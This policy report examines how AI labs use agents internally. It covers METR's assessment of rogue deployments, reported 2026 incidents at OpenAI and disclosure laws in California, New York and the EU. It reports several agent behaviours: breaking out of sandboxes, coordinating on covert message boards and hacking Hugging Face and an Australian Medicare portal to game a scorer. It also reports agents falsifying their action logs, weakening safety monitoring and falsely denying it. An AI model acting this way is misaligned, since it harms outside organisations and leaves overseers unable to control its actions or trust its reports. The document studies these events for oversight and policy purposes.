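METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their own AI agents. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI.

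METR asked whether the agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone's permission or knowledge. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring.

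This was a judgement about what agents could have done, and "plausibly" leaves considerable room for error. METR also expected that within months agents would become substantially better at making such deployments robust. Its assessment ended in mid-March, so it probably understates what today's agents could do, unless the companies' safeguards have improved as quickly.

METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have announced it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise private facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant,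 and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR was open about these compromises and said that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, a safeguard that earlier evaluators had often lacked. In *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far.

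The compromises would tend to make the companies look better, so they are unlikely to have produced the worrying main finding. But they make the finding harder to act on, because a customer or politician who wants to pressure the laboratory with the weakest safeguards cannot learn from the report which one it is. METR, a specialist overseer, can question a company and pass judgement on it, but unlike the SEC it cannot fine the company or order it to change.

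### How fast the research is moving

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. According to Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

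METR's estimate helps settle an earlier disagreement. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat smaller, and that AI's boost to productivity would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that making staff work about five times faster would be enough to double it. Redwood's guess looks closer so far, though progress on well-defined tasks may be faster than progress overall.

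The pace matters because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

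The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the estimates vary so widely. But the public version left out most of that uncertainty, and outsiders learned of it only because METR had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has.

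Outsiders cannot easily check any of these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is fair, and it will apply to almost any detailed evidence about how a laboratory uses AI in research.

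The press has reported that laboratories delegate research to AI. Scientific American covered Anthropic's June essay, and Scripps News ran an Associated Press story about METR's estimate, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Readers learn from these stories how quickly a company is moving or how much work AI does there, but not about a particular decision or anyone it harmed. They therefore have nothing to appeal against and no obvious demand to make, whereas England's pupils asked for their teachers' grades.

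### The laboratories' own reasons for caution

Laboratories have their own reasons to keep people in charge. A bad change can ruin an expensive training run, and customers do not want a model that cheats. Some of the people who build these systems also say they are worried. When OpenAI published its research figures in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

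OpenAI has acted on such worries at least once. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while the company tightened security and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI chose to accept this delay, but only after something had gone wrong. Knight Capital also had strong financial reasons to fix its trading software, but did not examine it closely enough until it had lost money.

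OpenAI's figures suggest that even a serious restriction may not slow research much. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed machines, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction may have made the work on Astra safer, but the total computing power in use hardly changed.

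Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or temporarily pause its most advanced development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It argues that if one laboratory paused alone, a different company would take the lead and little else would change. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it is probably right that a rival would use the time to catch up.

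The same pressure affects individual checks inside the company. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 20 days of human review. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them spent on review. Halving the review time would then shorten the project by 36%, compared with 10% before AI.

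The temptation to cut human review therefore grows as AI speeds up everything else, even if the review is as useful as before. In the condition for public pressure to prevent delegation, the saving $S$ rises while the chance that outsiders notice a missing code review stays close to zero. Conscientious staff may resist for a long time, but the delay they have to defend will look larger with each new model.

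Anthropic could hire more reviewers or accept slower progress. It could also let the automated reviewer approve more changes alone, the only option of the three that becomes more attractive as Claude improves. Anthropic expects Claude's code to be better than its engineers' code within the year. By then, an engineer who insists on reading every change will find it harder to point to mistakes that the automated reviewer would have missed.

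## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the public response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from the computers where OpenAI was testing them and attacked other organisations' systems. The public would not normally have heard of these tests, but within months California had sued OpenAI and Australia was planning a new regulator. The incidents help to show whether exposure puts pressure on a laboratory over the decisions it makes in private, or only over the harm it does to others.

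### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. An internal research model that the company did not plan to sell caused most of the trouble. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the sandboxes failed to do either.

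The first sign came on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July, the managers who handled the problem did not know how much the agents were communicating. Security staff repaired the service, closed a known weakness and let the tests resume.

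By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many of them were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part. Many of the others already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

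Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged activity on its own systems on 19 July, that its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out about a week late.

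The public would probably have heard of the intrusion whatever OpenAI did, because the victim announced it, but it might not have heard that AI agents at OpenAI were responsible. The message board that staff noticed in May better shows what happens when no victim comes forward. OpenAI did not describe the board publicly until August, when it was explaining the attack.

OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They could have caught the agents, but the company did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

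It makes sense to remove some safeguards from such a test, because a company learns little about the worst a model can do if safeguards hold it back. But monitoring the model without restricting it would not have spoiled the result. OpenAI had stronger protections on its customer products than on an experiment that could do more damage.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company between late July and mid-August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

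About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the scoring program worked than at stealing the answers. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading those records afterwards.

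OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier training runs and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also did not assess how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work, so they could not judge whether managers should have acted in May.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They left much of the analysis to AI agents because the transcripts were so long, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

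The researchers also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should force companies to accept this after serious incidents.

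METR wants deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the bad behaviour and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

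### The Medicare portal in Australia

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review billions of older training and test runs. By 12 August its security team had recorded that on 18 June an agent had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament.

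OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and about a month after OpenAI recorded it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives security tips from the public. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared early findings sooner.

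The Australian government was slow too, although most of the delay came before it received the email. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and that OpenAI apologised several days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had gained unauthorised access during internal training and evaluation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The chief executive, Sam Altman, avoided some of the publicity by not attending, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but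 avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

The agency learned that the agent had entered its website only when OpenAI told it. OpenAI found the June breach only because it was looking for incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, Australians might never have heard about the breach.

### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

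The agents had changed OpenAI's own safeguards, so no outsider had a loss to report. OpenAI published the cases anyway, which is evidence that a company will sometimes reveal a purely internal failure. But Australia's government and parliament were already examining its conduct by then, and silence would have been riskier than it was in May.

| Incident | Who noticed it | When the public learned | How it became public |
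|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate and reach the internet during training, from May | An OpenAI team, in late May | August | OpenAI, while explaining the Hugging Face attack |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Late September | The Australian government |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
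| Agents weaken OpenAI's monitoring, autumn | OpenAI | 20 October | OpenAI |

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The California Attorney General says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both figures cover the same kind of event, the public could read about fewer than a quarter of them, but OpenAI and the state's lawyers could easily be using different definitions.

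### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It moved staff to security and safety work and built stronger barriers between its agents and the internet. It also now requires its monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the more advanced Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use.

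The company is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules address the failure in May, when the people who saw the problem could not act on it.

None of these changes requires a person to approve an agent's actions in advance or to choose the experiments it runs. Agents now have less internet access and a stricter monitor, which is also software. A month after the break-in, the agents were still running for far more hours than OpenAI's research staff worked.

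OpenAI may eventually rely even less on people in an emergency, because it wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, as the SEC wanted for brokers after Knight Capital's losses. In July, the agents sent an average of nearly 300 messages every half-hour, so a person who takes 30 minutes to check an alarm may be too late. Automatic shutdown is sensible for the same reason that a trading firm needs a limit it can't override, though it won't satisfy someone who wants a human to run the laboratory's research.

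### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He is seeking financial penalties and a court order. In the complaint, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the company's decisions.

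It also accuses OpenAI of misleading people by promising that it kept such tests under strict control. Like the surviving claim against UnitedHealth, this claim depends on what the company promised, so a laboratory could weaken it by promising less. The nuisance claim is harder to weaken because it concerns the danger to others, regardless of what the company said.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". The objection is fair if other laboratories run similar risks, and METR had concluded in the spring that agents at all four companies it studied could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. But California has to show that a company's testing endangered the public, and the Hugging Face attack makes that much easier to show in OpenAI's case.

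The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, even an attorney general with the legal power to demand documents could not get a full list of the incidents, and an ordinary customer or journalist has much less chance of getting one.

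In its complaint, California touches on how laboratories do research. It mentions the race to have AI models build the next generation of models, and says the need for human oversight of AI development has never been greater. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration will lead to an irreversible loss of control. These passages explain why the case matters, but the wrongs California alleges in the opening pages are poor containment, poor monitoring and misleading the public.

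### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November, Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but acknowledged that its direct effects were minor. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September, but did not publish the review. Albanese suggested that this was for reasons of national security.

The Australian government plans a regulator for the most advanced AI, with power to impose large penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development. They would also have to report incidents quickly, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)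 reports that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out independent checks.

These plans go further than the breach required. To protect its websites, the government could have asked companies to report only attacks on Australian systems. A duty to report misaligned behaviour could also cover an agent that disables a monitor inside an American laboratory and harms no one outside it. The exact scope is still uncertain, because the review, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

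The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm. It would apply if a model behaved harmfully and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded." At the time it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

Legislation is not due until 2027, and Australia, as a small market, may struggle to make American companies open their laboratories. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. Still, the government had produced a plan for a new regulator within seven weeks of the breach becoming public, even though the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor.

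### Pressure over harm, and pressure over delegation

California and Australia objected to the intrusions into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, to OpenAI's weak controls, and to its delay. OpenAI did not notice the first attack for a week and waited 84 days to report the second. The governments would have had much the same complaints if OpenAI had hired human hackers to test its security and they had broken into the same systems on their own initiative.

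If OpenAI's agents had instead chosen every experiment for a year without leaving their sandboxes, nobody outside the company would have lost data, and neither government would have had much reason to act. Yet that case may be more serious for the control of advanced AI than the actual incidents, because a year of research that people don't understand could shape every later model.

The response in 2026 is therefore strong evidence that the public and its representatives can punish a laboratory for hurting outsiders, but weak evidence that they will object to delegation itself. Australia's proposed offence would meet one part of legitimacy demand, the wish for someone to answer for what a machine does. But it would still let companies give agents as much of the research as they like, provided they take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

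Harm to outsiders can still affect delegation indirectly. A laboratory that fears a lawsuit may give its agents fewer permissions, and OpenAI's largest training run stayed on hold for weeks at considerable cost. But the company can reduce that fear with better sandboxes and monitors. Once these work well enough to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, they would let OpenAI delegate more research with less risk of exposure.

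Opinion polls from 2026 do little to separate the two kinds of pressure. The ITIF poll took place in February, months before the attack. Rutgers was partway through its survey when OpenAI admitted its part, but the survey's main questions about who should decide were about decisions affecting individuals, such as loans and parole. The AI Policy Institute's poll found support for mandatory safety standards, but someone can want strict standards for AI companies without minding whether people or agents write the companies' code.

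Pollsters could easily separate fear of accidents from dislike of delegating decisions to AI. They could describe one laboratory where AI agents design experiments safely and another where human researchers cause an accident, then ask which worries people more. A question that mentions only rogue agents would mix the two concerns.

### Staff as a channel to the public

An OpenAI team saw the agents communicating in late May, well before anyone outside the company, including Hugging Face, had reason to look. Employees are often the only people who can warn the public about an internal problem while it is still small. Former staff and leaked documents exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, and intelligence officers described the 20-second checks in Gaza.

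On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

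The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Both may also be partly right. A company has real secrets, including security weaknesses and training methods that rivals would like to copy, and an employee could break a legitimate rule while trying to help an evaluator. The rule could also be so broad that no one can do the job properly without risking a breach.

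Even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining researchers may now be more careful about what they tell METR. That would make both employees and outside evaluators less useful as sources of information, because evaluators depend on employees to point out which of a million transcripts deserve attention. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff for answering their questions during the August investigation, and they needed the company to supply fuller data after their early drafts noted gaps.

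Researchers who leave can speak more freely, but they soon no longer know what the agents are doing. Those who stay have to judge whether an odd result is serious enough to risk their jobs over, often before anyone understands it. Whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports a clear danger to the authorities, but it is less likely to help one who wants to ask an outside expert whether a strange message between two agents means anything.

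## Rules on disclosing how laboratories use AI internally

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to tell state officials about the dangers of using their models internally. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the EU has related rules. Most of what companies report under these laws stays with officials, who have few ways to check it. None of the laws requires a human to make any decision inside a laboratory.

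*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three sets of rules with a proposed federal law and finds similar weaknesses in all of them. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Companies assess a model at particular moments, although it keeps changing. Regulators do not know which models a company has, so they may not know what to ask for.

### California's SB 53

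California's SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one of a few ways such as escaping its developer's control, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

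The company must publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments, but only when it makes the model available to others. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these summaries from public records requests and requires the office to show them only to staff who need them. The words "any assessment" may also mean that a company need not send a summary for a quarter in which it made no assessment.

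An earlier version of SB 53 required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models and to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis, dated 11 September 2025, mentions that the changes had gone into print late the week before and that some advocates might not have had time to respond. The governor signed the bill 18 days later.

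This looks like quiet politics as Culpepper describes it, but the bill's sponsor also had good reason to compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before, so confidential summaries may have been the most he would accept.

### Which incidents companies must report

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model.

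A company must report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, if the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This is the most useful part of the list for AI research, because it covers events that nobody outside the company would notice. It still leaves out a lot. The agent in the earlier example, which removed a logging step to speed up a training run, deceived nobody, so its company would have nothing to report even if the missing records would have revealed a serious fault. The OpenAI agent that weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it comes closer to being reportable, but OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether the episode had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

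*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes that even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI is less definite, and says it is far from clear whether the attack triggered the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, told Pho's publisher, Mission Local, that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after the attack.

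California sued OpenAI in November, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect. The first page of the complaint does not cite the law. The California Attorney General describes OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control as something the company "recently admitted". This suggests but does not prove that the state's lawyers had not received that number through the new reporting system.

### Who can blow the whistle

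SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

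That list does not include outside evaluators or journalists, so a safety researcher who asked METR about a strange exchange between two agents would get no protection from this part of the law. An engineer who found the same exchange while working on something else would have even less protection. California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report a suspected violation to the authorities, but removing a logging step may not violate any law.

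Late amendments to California's AI law removed its whistleblower protections for contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) harshly criticizes how far those changes narrowed the law, but "illusion" is too strong for the employees it still covers. If one of them sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on those concerns.

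### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of its definitions and duties come from California's law, including the requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

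The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter in several ways. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. They need the regulator's agreement to send their summaries less often than every three months. A second violation can cost up to $3 million. The regulator is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, and the large developers pay its running costs.

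Large developers must also register with the office, which will publish a list of them. The registration covers a company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not which models it is using. New York's law has no whistleblower section. It also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a laboratory could avoid it by developing and running an internal model entirely in California.

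New York's officials have more freedom than California's to share what they learn. They may pass the summaries of internal use to other parts of government, including the attorney general. California's law allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports. From 2028, the New York office must also write a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office can also create further reporting or publication requirements without a new law. New York's officials could probably tell the public how much research the laboratories delegate to AI before California's could.

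### The EU's rules on a company's own use

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". The Act exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption covers a laboratory that uses a model to help build its next commercial product, because the model is already in use and the purpose is commercial. That seems the better reading, but no one has tested it.

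The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and these rules apply once a developer places a model on the market. The act's preamble extends them slightly by treating a model as on the market if the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A laboratory that connects a model to its own code and servers probably meets this condition.

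Developers can show that they follow the rules for general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also prepare a detailed report on each model they place on the market. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this report must describe how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This requirement comes closer than anything in the American laws to making developers disclose whether people or AI models do their research.

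Kwon and Casper expect that, for a model that stays inside the company, regulators will receive mainly a high-level framework and reports of any serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, because if connecting a model to the company's own systems counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe the full report. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a company that values secrecy has reason to prefer the narrower reading.

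| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reports about internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | High-level framework; a detailed report if the model counts as being on the market |
| How often | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the regulator agrees otherwise | When the company judges that a model has changed materially |
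| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| How officials can check them | No procedure for verification | No procedure for verification | Can request further documents |

### Why officials may still know little

Both state laws require companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many of them use it or how much they rely on it. A model might begin as an experiment for ten engineers and write most of the company's code a few months later, without a clear point at which its use became extensive.

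Even where the rules clearly apply, disclosure can come late. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model can do far more than it could in January, but if the company treats every change as minor, it has no duty to tell anyone before the next summary. The EU's code handles this somewhat better because it requires a new assessment when changes undermine the company's earlier case that the model is safe, though the company still decides when that has happened.

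A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself, which is far more than California or New York will receive. But officials cannot demand a model they don't know exists. The bill would prohibit only the release of a model that fails to comply, so a company could keep using one internally.

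American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see live monitoring data. Kwon and Casper cite this arrangement to show that regulators can watch dangerous work without making a company's secrets public. For AI, they suggest that companies could keep detailed logs for officials to inspect, and that duties could begin when a model does work the company depends on or gets access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls that use. Officials would need the expertise to understand what they saw. They would also have to rely on the company to tell them what the model was doing, unless the law used something easier to measure, such as the computing power the model uses, but that might miss a small model with dangerous access.

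### What has come out so far

California has a website where companies and members of the public can confidentially submit incident reports, and companies can also send their summaries of internal use (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). No public count of these submissions appears to exist. The first yearly report to the legislature and the governor is due from January 2027. It will contain anonymous, combined information about incidents, but the law does not require it to cover the summaries of internal use.

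Legislators may see individual incident reports before then, but CalMatters (2025) explains that even their copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets. In September 2026, Mission Local reported that state lawmakers found it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law, so voters have little hope of knowing.

Outsiders have had more success checking compliance with the parts of SB 53 that companies must carry out in public. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest model release, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had released the model. If OpenAI had only used it internally, the group would probably not have known about any possible violation.

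The company also decides how demanding its published framework is. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, but the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, warned that many of them were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. The 30-day rule at least makes a retreat easier to notice.

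AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Because the laws are so similar, California's early decisions about how to apply its own could influence the other two. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also suggests that those decisions could have effects elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

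### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked for outside auditors, an idea that California's legislators dropped. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

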